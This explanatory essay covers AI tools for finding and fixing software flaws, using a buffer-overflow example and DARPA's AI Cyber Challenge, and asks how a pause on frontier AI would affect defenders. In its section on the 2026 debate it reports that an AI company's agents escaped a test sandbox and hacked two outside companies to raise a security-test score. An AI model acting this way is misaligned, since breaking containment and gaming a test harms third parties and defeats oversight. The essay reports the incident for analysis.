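# AI that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities, and how much of that defense a pause on frontier AI would postpone

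## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what slowing AI would mean

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. Nearly every large program contains some. For decades people looked for them by hand or with fairly simple tools, and those who wanted to fix flaws competed with those who wanted to exploit them. Both sides now use AI systems. These systems find many real vulnerabilities, write some of the repairs, and help programmers translate old code into safer programming languages.

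Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems have started to argue that they should build the next ones more slowly. A common objection is that this would also slow the repair of software flaws, leaving hospitals, banks and power grids open to attack for longer. The strength of this objection depends on which parts of the repair work AI speeds up, and on what exactly a slowdown would cover.

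### One flaw, from mistake to repair

Suppose that a small company makes an internet-connected controller for water pumps. Its programmers did not write everything themselves. To handle messages from other devices they took a free library (a package of ready-made code), and when another device connects and sends its name, the library runs these lines of C:

```c
void greet_device(const char *name)
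{
    char buffer[16];
    strcpy(buffer, name);
    log_message(buffer);
}
```

The third line sets aside sixteen bytes of memory, enough for fifteen characters and the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C. The `strcpy` function copies the name until it reaches that zero byte, without checking how much room there is. A device named "pump-7" causes no trouble. A name of 200 characters fills the sixteen bytes and overwrites the memory next to them, which on most machines includes the return address, where the processor continues once the function ends. Attackers who can replace that address with their own can make the controller run instructions of their choice. They could then switch off the pumps or use the controller to attack the rest of the water company's network.

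An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Modern compilers and operating systems make exploits harder to write by adding protections that an attacker has to get around. But even an unskilled attacker can crash the controller by sending a very long name.

The repair replaces the `strcpy` line with this one:

```c
    snprintf(buffer, sizeof buffer, "%s", name);
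```

Now the program copies at most fifteen characters and drops the rest. A change to the code that removes a vulnerability is a patch. (Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, rule out most errors of this kind from the start.)

Typing the line takes a minute. Getting from the mistake to a safe pump takes five stages, and different people are responsible for them.

First, somebody has to notice that the copy has no length check. This could be a security researcher, an employee of the pump company, a criminal, or the library's maintainer, who is responsible for the project and decides which changes enter it. The flaw is a zero-day until the people who could fix it have done so, even if they already know about it.

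The next step is to confirm the flaw, because many suspected flaws turn out not to be real. For example, another part of the library might already cut every name to ten characters, so no long name can reach the code that copies it. The finder or the maintainer has to build an input that triggers the failure, work out whether an attacker could deliver it, and judge how much damage would follow. A confirmed flaw in widely used software usually gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

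The maintainer writes a patch or reviews someone else's, then tests that nothing else has broken. Patches are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, a patch that rejects names longer than sixteen characters still lets through a name of exactly sixteen, which, with its zero byte, is one byte too long for a sixteen-byte buffer.

Releasing means publishing a corrected version. The maintainer can release only the library, so the pump company has to build the new version into the pump controller's software, test the result, and publish its own update. Every other company that used the library has to do the same with its own software.

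Installing a fix is up to whoever runs each machine. A phone or a web browser may update itself overnight, but a water company may need to wait for a quiet week, send a technician and stop the pump.

Until the water company installs the update, its controller still runs the old line of code, and an attacker can still use the same long name against it. The release also increases the risk in one way, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one, see where a length check was added, and infer what was missing. Hardening means making software in use harder to attack, by installing patches, rewriting code or adding protections. A maintainer who publishes a patch has therefore not yet hardened the controller. If AI doubled the number of flaws found but nobody installed more updates than before, the pumps would be no safer.

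### What a language model adds

Before AI, people found flaws in four main ways. They read the code, which works well but is slow. They used static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Such a tool would immediately flag the bare `strcpy` above, but also many harmless lines. They used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer would eventually try a very long name. Companies also offered bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws.

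A language model can work more like a human reviewer, reading the code together with its comments and documentation and picking out places where the code does not do what its programmers evidently meant. This includes mistakes a fuzzer tends to miss because nothing crashes, such as a page that doesn't check whether the visitor has logged in. The model can also write a test input, run it, look at the result, try again and draft a patch. To do this it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up its work and checks its results. A fuzzer is often one of those tools. A system that finds, confirms and patches vulnerabilities without human help is called a cyber reasoning system.

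This most directly affects finding, confirming and fixing flaws. Releasing and installing the fixes depend much more on companies' test schedules and on whether someone is free to visit the pump.

How much that matters depends on the software. Critical software is software that many other systems depend on, or whose takeover could do serious harm beyond the machine it runs on. It includes operating systems such as Windows and Linux, widely used open-source libraries such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and the industrial control systems that run pumps, turbines and factory lines. A large operating-system company has paid security staff and automatic updates. An open-source library may have only one or two volunteers, so reports can pile up before anyone confirms them. Patches for industrial control systems are more likely to be delayed at the last stage, installation,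 because owners are reluctant to stop the machinery.

### The argument over speed in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. Altman later told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Hardening is his reason for going slower, but in the objection about slower repairs it is a reason to keep going. Which view is closer to the truth depends a lot on which of the five stages is holding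 up repairs.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say industry, government and society may therefore need the option of gaining more time, partly to develop security measures. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and there is no way to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to create one.

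The letter asks for a way to slow AI development, but as thezvi stresses, it does not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter too mild and expects the security measures it discusses to be futile once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve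 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The September plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to make each model safe and outsiders have time to check, not that training stops. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now.

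Calls to slow AI drew a mixed response, judging by TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States leads China in AI and should stay ahead, while Beijing called the appeals fearmongering. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, doubted that restrictions by individual companies or countries would hold until the United States, China and the main AI developers negotiated together.

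In the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He also makes a version of the defenders' case, that AI systems pointed in the right direction are likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Amodei wants a law based on five principles, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) or start using it internally. Government or licensed testers would examine the models, backed by the power to block both release and internal training. Evaluators would sit inside the companies. The law would set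 a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Above certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

At the same time, Anthropic took steps of its own, including delaying pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei describes the delay as very substantial in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (essay quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

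One result of the delay bears directly on the objection about repairs. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that the company's own models did much of the finding. So a company that postponed its next model says the postponement helped it improve its security, using models it already had. This evidence is limited, because the count is Amodei's own and an "issue" could be anything from a serious flaw to a careless setting. Anthropic also runs the affected systems itself, so it did not have to wait for outside users to install the fixes.

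### Four things that people call slowing AI

"Slowing" AI covers measures that would affect defenders quite differently. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction, but leaves the method open. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the methods into limits on inputs, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. For software security, it is more useful to sort them by how they affect the models that defenders use.

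The bluntest way to slow AI is a pause, which here means halting the training of stronger models for a set or open-ended time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. An attempt to negotiate an international slowdown would follow. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. During a pause, defenders would keep every model they already had, but they would go without the next one, which might find or fix flaws that existing models cannot.

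Amodei opposes a general pause that applies however safe the models are, but he is more favorable to a conditional halt. He discusses two ways to slow development: limiting computing power for research and blocking models without matching safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he prefers the block because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company whose models lacked those safeguards would have to stop for a while.

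One way to slow AI is to cap the computing power that goes into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors verify the disclosures, and that companies then shift some of that power away from making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, the share going to that research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Defenders would keep their models under this plan too, and might get more use out of them, since running a model over millions of lines of code takes a lot of computing power. It is uncertain whether any of the extra capacity would go to security work. Leicht warns that such limits, though easy to measure and agree on, look fairly easy to game.

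For a set time after training a new model, a waiting period restricts only the company's use of that model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. Defenders keep what they have, and some may get the new model immediately, since Parekh notes that safety and security work can still use it during Anthropic's waiting period.

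How a deployment lag affects defenders depends on its terms. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag that restricts only the company's internal use from one that also covers outside use. Under the broader lag, defenders outside the company could have to wait too. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a nearly opposite proposal from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which the lag would begin only when the company releases the model to the public. Patel reasons that a company too worried to release a model should certainly not be using it to build a stronger one. His rule would give companies a motive to release sooner, so both defenders and attackers would get new models earlier.

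Restricting access to a finished model need not slow AI development. In spring 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. More recently, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it has improved its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to catch harmful requests, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Meanwhile, defenders still have the older models. If Anthropic gives selected organizations access to the new one, it is more likely to choose a large software company than the volunteer who maintains the library inside the pump controller.

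None of these measures, in its ordinary form, takes away a model that defenders already use. A government could go further and order companies to withdraw models from service, but open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, would keep working on every computer that already has a copy.

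## Three views of what a pause would cost defenders

Defenders would normally keep their current models during a pause, so the dispute is about the models they would otherwise get next. Some security specialists expect AI to finally give defenders an advantage over attackers. If they are right, a pause would forgo a large gain. Others say that people cannot keep up with the flaws existing models find, which suggests that a pause would postpone very little. A third group thinks slower progress would help defenders by giving them time to install fixes before attackers get stronger tools.

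Most of these people were arguing about who should have access to a powerful model or why so much software stays unpatched, and few were writing about a pause. Applying their reasons to a pause requires a further inference, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

### A pause would forgo a large gain

This view starts from how badly defenders are already doing. Companies test their security by having friendly hackers try to break in (a penetration test). Joshua Saxe, who has seen many of these tests over a long career in the industry, writes in a June 2026 post, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, that the testers succeeded "to an alarming degree" wherever he worked. He blames a large backlog of old mistakes and neglected repairs that nobody has time to clear. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise says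 that attackers have historically had large structural advantages.

Saxe hopes AI could reverse this. For every human security engineer there might eventually be a hundred AI agents that find and fix bugs, spot badly configured systems and help people repair them. In time the agents might do the repairs alone.

Attackers can use the same models, but Saxe expects them to gain less because they can already break into almost any organization they choose. If a shortage of new flaws had been holding them back, AI tools should have caused a surge in break-ins, and by June he had not seen one. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on July 1, Saxe (2026) adds that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run AI. Defenders also control the software, so they can check it before releasing it.

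Defenders' advantage might grow as models improve. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* argues that a system designed and run by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not break in. On this reasoning, stronger models bring defenders closer to leaving attackers nothing to exploit, and each month of delay leaves hospitals and water companies with unfixed flaws for longer.

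However, new code keeps adding flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from another Washington think tank, cites experts' warnings that AI introduces vulnerabilities in over 10 percent of the code it generates. The report still predicts that AI will transform American defenses if organizations adopt it quickly, but notes that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects.

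Saxe's claim that attackers have gained little also looks weaker than it did in the summer. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign that began on August 31. A single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server that many schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that attackers had been short of working exploits for newly public flaws after all.

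Both of Saxe's posts oppose restricting access to models, which is different from a pause. In the June post, he attacks what he calls the "Mythos ban". That month the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them on June 30, according to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program. Such a restriction takes a finished model away from people who could be scanning their code with it today. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* similarly objects to offering new models only to selected defenders, because attackers find other capable models while the defenders left out cannot use the best ones.

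Saxe's argument counts against a pause only if the next model will do something important for defenders that current models cannot. Saxe does not argue this in his posts, and parts of them suggest otherwise. He calls frontier language models only one ingredient and says the hard work is building dependable defensive systems on top of them. His list of what lets attackers in includes administration pages open to the internet, accounts without a second login check, and old software with known flaws. A company can start fixing all of these without a better model.

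In spring 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and security executives argued against it. Yiga's *Halt and Catch Fire* (2023) collects several replies. John Ayers of the security firm Cyderes said that criminals would not stop just because businesses had paused. Roger Thornton, an investor, thought that only the kind-hearted would comply, and that they would fall behind. Andrew Robinson of 6clicks warned that defenders who paused for six months would probably be unprepared for an onslaught of AI-written phishing and malware. VentureBeat's *Cybersecurity experts argue that pausing GPT-4 development is pointless* quotes Steve Grobman of McAfee making a similar argument, but also says a pause would give security teams a temporary reprieve in which to prepare.

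Robinson's warning confuses a pause on training stronger models with a ban on using existing ones. The letter asked for a pause on training, so defenders could have kept using GPT-4 to catch phishing emails. Several of these executives also had security products to sell.

The argument that not everyone would obey a pause has grown stronger since 2023. Saxe estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and Aspen Digital notes that six of the seven best open models in early July were Chinese. If only American companies paused, the models available to attackers would keep improving while defenders waited. This is probably the best security argument against a pause, but it applies mainly to a pause that one country adopts alone.

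Some supporters of restraint accept that it has drawbacks of this kind. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, wants humanity to be able to slow AI down. Yet his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) warns that restraint could delay the benefits of AI, give up ground to authoritarian governments, and create "overhangs", in which progress builds up and then harms a society that has not adapted to it. The essay is about AI in general. For software, an overhang might mean that several years' worth of hidden flaws came to light within a few weeks of the pause ending.

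### A pause would postpone little

In September 2025 Rob Joyce doubted that AI would find and patch flaws before criminals could use them, because "we suck at patching." Joyce had been President Trump's top cyber adviser and had run the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate and its elite hacking unit. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he accepted that AI had already overtaken people at finding flaws. An AI agent called XBOW had topped the rankings at HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws to companies. Joyce also thought that Google and other large companies might patch quickly.

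He worried about everything else, because much of the technology in use is too old for its makers to support or has nobody who can install a patch. He expected such software to become the biggest source of risk as AI found flaws faster than people could fix them. He compared the possible result to a firestorm that burns everything down before people can rebuild.

Joyce was answering optimists about AI, not opponents of a pause, but his objection implies that a better tool for finding flaws does little for defenders who already have more flaws than they can fix.

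More evidence for this had appeared by summer 2026. Aspen Digital reviewed the months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and concluded that finding vulnerabilities "has stopped being the constraint". It listed the remaining limits as confirming reported flaws, maintainers' capacity, and how fast users can absorb patches. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Mythos to secure critical software, maintainers had by late May fixed only 75 of roughly 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. Several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, found the same worry among security experts in Las Vegas in August.

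Suppose the volunteer who maintains the pump controller's library can deal with ten reports a week and receives fifty. A model that finds twice as many flaws would raise the number of reports to a hundred, but the volunteer would still deal with only ten. Postponing that model by a year would therefore delay almost no repairs. The postponement would matter more if the model could also confirm reports and write good patches, or if it were better at picking out the ten most important flaws.

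David J. Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, is one of the few writers to consider a slowdown directly. Bianco (2026), in *Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”*, thinks a slowdown is unlikely to have much effect on cybersecurity. He says that models are already very good at security work and that the newest bring only incremental improvements. Defenders have not learned to use the models as fast as the models have improved, so a better harness might now be worth more than a better model.

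Bianco also points out that many organizations still neglect basics such as keeping a full list of their machines, limiting what each account may do, and dividing their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017 and writes as MalwareTech, says in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks are not especially new and that none require AI.

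The other half of the argument is that defenders would keep using AI throughout a slowdown, and might use more of it. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed "while continuing to deploy AI". Parrack argues that America's advantage lies more in its computing power, about nine times China's, than in its research lead of a few months. Computing power limits how many AI agents a country can run, so even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run several AI defenders for each Chinese AI attacker.

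The ratio could be even higher. Parrack estimates that if China used half its computing power for research, each American company could match that effort with a small fraction of its own. The United States would then have about 17 times as much computing power left for using AI as China. This argument is about rivalry between states, and as with caps on research computing, nothing guarantees that the spare capacity would go to security work. But it shows why slower research need not mean less AI used for defense.

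Some of the measures under discussion would also delay new models only slightly. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues. A 60-to-90-day waiting period on every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, such measures would do little harm to defenders but would also gain little time.

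Bianco gives no measurements to support the claim that recent improvements are small. A model that was only slightly better at finding flaws could also be much better at repairing them, which would remove the bottleneck that Joyce and Aspen Digital describe. CSIS expects models to help experts develop and deploy patches as well as find flaws, which is one reason it wants defenders to adopt AI quickly.

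Defenders also cannot be sure of keeping the models they have. The export restrictions in June showed that a government may intervene, and a company's own safeguards can also block defenders' work. Aspen Digital reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safety filters on commercial frontier models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. In response to the repair backlog, Aspen Digital wants the government to get AI tools to the operators of critical infrastructure, along with people who know how to check the results. It opposes restrictions on models, though supporters of a pause might draw a different lesson from the backlog.

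### Slower progress would help defenders

Some of the defenders' work takes as long as it did before AI. If AI sped up everything equally, it might favor neither side. Suppose a flaw in the pump controller becomes public, and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit. The maintainer needs 10 days to write a patch and the water company needs another 20 to install it, so attackers can use the flaw for 10 days.

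Now suppose that AI makes both the exploit and the patch ten times faster to write, but the technician still takes 20 days to come. The exploit is ready on day 2 and the pump is safe on day 21. The dangerous period grows from 10 days to 19, even though AI sped up both sides' coding equally.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, consulted experts and similarly concluded in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that recent advances are likely to favor attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the steps and time needed to find a flaw, write an exploit and deceive a victim. Defenders' work is harder to shorten, because monitoring systems, checking alerts, coordinating several teams and maintaining software all have to fit into complicated systems and organizations. The result is a period of elevated risk in which attackers improve faster than defenders can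 adapt.

The National Academies think AI may favor defenders in the long run, who could continuously search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders. Defenders know their own systems, an advantage attackers would find hard to copy. It is unclear how long the dangerous period will last. CSIS also expects severe vulnerability until AI defenses are fully in place, and a writer in Lawfare calls the idea that AI could protect everyone's systems speculative.

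Several practitioners say that the time for installing fixes is already very short. Joyce (2026), who also doubts that people will install fixes, writes in *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses* that the time from discovering a flaw to turning it into a weapon has fallen from weeks to hours. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) likewise warns that organizations may have only hours to patch a flaw once it becomes public.

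Defenders can gain time by using a new model before attackers have anything like it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare this to a quarantine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, patients overwhelmed hospitals by arriving faster than they could be treated, and newly found flaws could overwhelm software maintainers in the same way. Maintainers cannot simply patch faster, because a careless patch can do harm, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did to many airports in 2024. By limiting access, AI companies create an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Defenders can use that time to find flaws, fix them and distribute the patches.

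At an event in New York in May 2026 with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, Dario Amodei guessed that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Anthropic's and said that defenders had roughly that long to fix the flaws Mythos had found. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Amodei saying that there were tens of thousands of these flaws and that only a small fraction had been fixed. But he also said that "if we handle this right" the world could end up in a better position, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

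The early end of that window, November 2026, has passed. Other estimates of the gap are close to Amodei's. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, and Aspen Digital cites a British government assessment that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind.

None of this was originally an argument for a pause. At the May event, Amodei even criticized the idea of approving AI models the way the US government approves drugs, saying that the drug regulator slows medical progress. But the argument extends to a pause. Suppose attackers get the equivalent of each new model eight months after defenders do, and an even stronger model appears every four months. Defenders would then face a second batch of newly findable flaws halfway through the time they had to fix the first. A pause would delay the second batch, so that maintainers could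 finish fixing the first before starting on it. It would not extend the deadline for the first batch, because other developers would still be catching up.

However, the same pause would use up defenders' head start, which exists only because the best models are better than those available to attackers. If American companies paused for eight months while everyone else caught up, defenders would have no better models than attackers. An international pause would avoid this, as long as countries kept to it. A pause by one country might also slow its rivals somewhat if they rely on copying its models, for example by training on the models' answers. Theft of a new model would end the head start immediately, and Parrack adds that slower development would give American companies time to protect their models from it.

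Time alone does not fix vulnerabilities, either. Ee and Kraprayoon point to China, which kept Covid-19 out for about two years but vaccinated too few of its vulnerable elderly people, then suffered a devastating wave of deaths when it lifted its controls. In security, the vulnerable include hospitals, ports and small utilities. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for turning AI models into tools that a water utility can use, and send engineers to install them.

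They also accept that a buffer would delay the release of useful models, make it harder for outsiders to check what AI companies say about them, and leave organizations without access behind those that have it. The National Academies think that limits on access and on exports of critical hardware might gain time, but doubt that the limits would be complete or lasting, because strong open-weight models keep spreading. In the August campaign against schools, for example, the operator used a cheap open-weight model that a pause on frontier development would not have affected.

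### The facts that would settle it

Much of this disagreement depends on five factual questions, one of which is whether finding more flaws requires stronger models. If better harnesses around existing models would find most of the remaining flaws, a pause would barely delay defenders. It would also give them little protection, because attackers can build harnesses too. If each new model finds flaws that earlier models could not, a pause would keep both sides from finding those flaws. Whether that is good depends on whether attackers or defenders would have used them first.

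The effect of a pause also depends on whether AI-written fixes work. Saxe's hundred agents are valuable only if maintainers can trust most of their patches without long checks. If they can, and if stronger models write noticeably better patches, a pause would delay the help that the volunteer with fifty reports a week needs most. If every patch still needs hours of a maintainer's attention, Joyce and Aspen Digital are right about where the delay is, and the next model would do less to shorten it.

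How much a pause would harm defenders depends partly on how fast users install fixes. When installation is slow and no AI model can speed it up, a pause does less harm, because stronger models would not get repairs to water companies' pumps any sooner. The extra time is also more valuable in that case, provided the companies use it. Where software updates itself, defenders gain more from a faster supply of patches.

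Translating an old library from C into Rust removes most of its memory errors at once, including those nobody has found. If existing models can do this reliably for large programs, the work can continue through a pause. If it requires much stronger models, it might be the largest benefit that a pause would postpone.

Finally, fixing flaws may not reduce attacks. Criminals can steal passwords, trick employees, or use old flaws that have had patches for years. If attackers were never short of new flaws, as Saxe reasons, removing those flaws may not stop many attackers, which would weaken his own side of the argument.

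## What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. It was the largest public test so far of whether AI can find flaws and produce working patches without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and the top seven in the August 2024 semifinal advanced to a final, whose results came out in August 2025. The contest covered finding, confirming and fixing flaws, but not releasing or installing the fixes.

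### The rules

An earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, used small programs written for an artificial operating system. AIxCC used real open-source projects in C and Java, such as the network analyzer Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The organizers planted flaws in a copy of each project. They wrote most of these by hand, taking ideas from old flaws, so that language models could not have seen them in training. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the final, describes the design.

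Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some tasks, and six hours to find what a recent change had broken in others. Most projects came with test drivers, small programs that pass an input to one part of the code. For the library in the pump controller, a driver might pass a name to `greet_device`. The final lasted about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

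A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, 6 for a patch, and 1 for correctly judging whether a report from a static analysis tool was genuine. These points fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Linking submissions about the same flaw earned extra points. A system that immediately found and patched a flaw and linked the two submissions would get 12 points, only 2 of them for finding the flaw.

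Wrong submissions reduced the score. The organizers multiplied the points for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of accurate submissions. A system that was right nine times in ten lost only 0.01 percent of its points, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 percent. A maintainer who received one bad report for every good one would probably be much less lenient.

### From source code to a tested patch

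The seven systems differed a lot in detail, but most followed roughly the same steps. Suppose one of them received the pump controller's library.

The system first builds the library, turning the source code into a program that can run. One version contains sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. Without them, a name slightly too long might overwrite a few bytes and cause no visible trouble. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also builds a version that records which lines each input reaches, according to the team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

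Next the system decides where to look. If the task concerns a recent change, it focuses on the changed lines and nearby code. For a whole project, several systems run static analysis tools and use language models to pick out suspicious functions, such as one that calls `strcpy` on a name received from another device.

Then it starts fuzzing, beginning with a few sample inputs, changing them at random, and keeping the changed ones that reach new code. This would soon crash the function if it were tested on its own. But if the library reads the name only after verifying the message's checksum, random changes would nearly always break the checksum, so the fuzzer would rarely reach the faulty line.

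A language model can read the checking code and write a short Python script that produces valid messages with very long names. The fuzzer then uses these messages as new starting points. A model can also write an input aimed at one suspected flaw, and even its failed attempts help the fuzzer. In Theori's system, which came third, the fuzzer sometimes used a failed attempt to crash the program before the model could (Theori, 2025).

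After a crash, the system runs the same input again to confirm it. If the task concerns a recent change, the system also tries the input on the old version, because a crash there means the change didn't cause the flaw. It then groups similar crashes, usually by comparing which functions were running, since a thousand different inputs may all trigger the same flaw. Kim and colleagues, whose logs are incomplete, report that Atlantis produced 1,003 triggering inputs in the final, of which 118 passed verification.

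A patching agent, which is a language model with tools for searching and editing code, now looks for the cause of the crash and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the library and runs the triggering input again, usually along with the project's own tests. If any of these steps fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. These checks can be slow. Team Atlanta needed more than ten minutes to check a single patch for the web server nginx, which limited how many agents it could use.

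A patch can pass these tests and still be wrong. The patch from earlier that still accepts a name of exactly sixteen characters would pass a test with a 200-character name. To catch such partial repairs, the organizers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs, and people reviewed the patches afterwards.

### How the top three systems differed

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won by running many methods side by side. Its system, Atlantis, contains three separate systems for finding flaws, which the team made different so that if one failed the others would keep working. One depends on heavily modified builds of each program, while another leaves the builds mostly alone and uses language models more. Several patching agents work on the same flaw, and Atlantis takes the first valid patch. It never submitted a patch without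 an input that triggered the flaw.

Even so, one line of code nearly ruined Atlantis. Team Atlanta wanted the system to leave the test drivers alone, so it barred patches to any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project, so the rule would have blocked every patch.

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, relied mainly on conventional tools and used language models where those fell short. Its system, Buttercup, uses a model to write inputs for the fuzzer and divides patching among seven agents, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025). The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if it split the work into small, clear tasks.

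Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, used language models for most of the work. Its system, RoboDuck, can find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and patch the code without fuzzing, though it also runs a fuzzer as a backup. The main difficulty is false alarms. About 99.9 percent of the warnings from the static analysis tool Theori used were wrong.

RoboDuck therefore starts by having a model quickly score each suspected flaw, for about a tenth of a cent each. An agent then examines the highest-scoring fifth more carefully, for about 50 cents each. With 10,000 suspected flaws, this would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined all of them.

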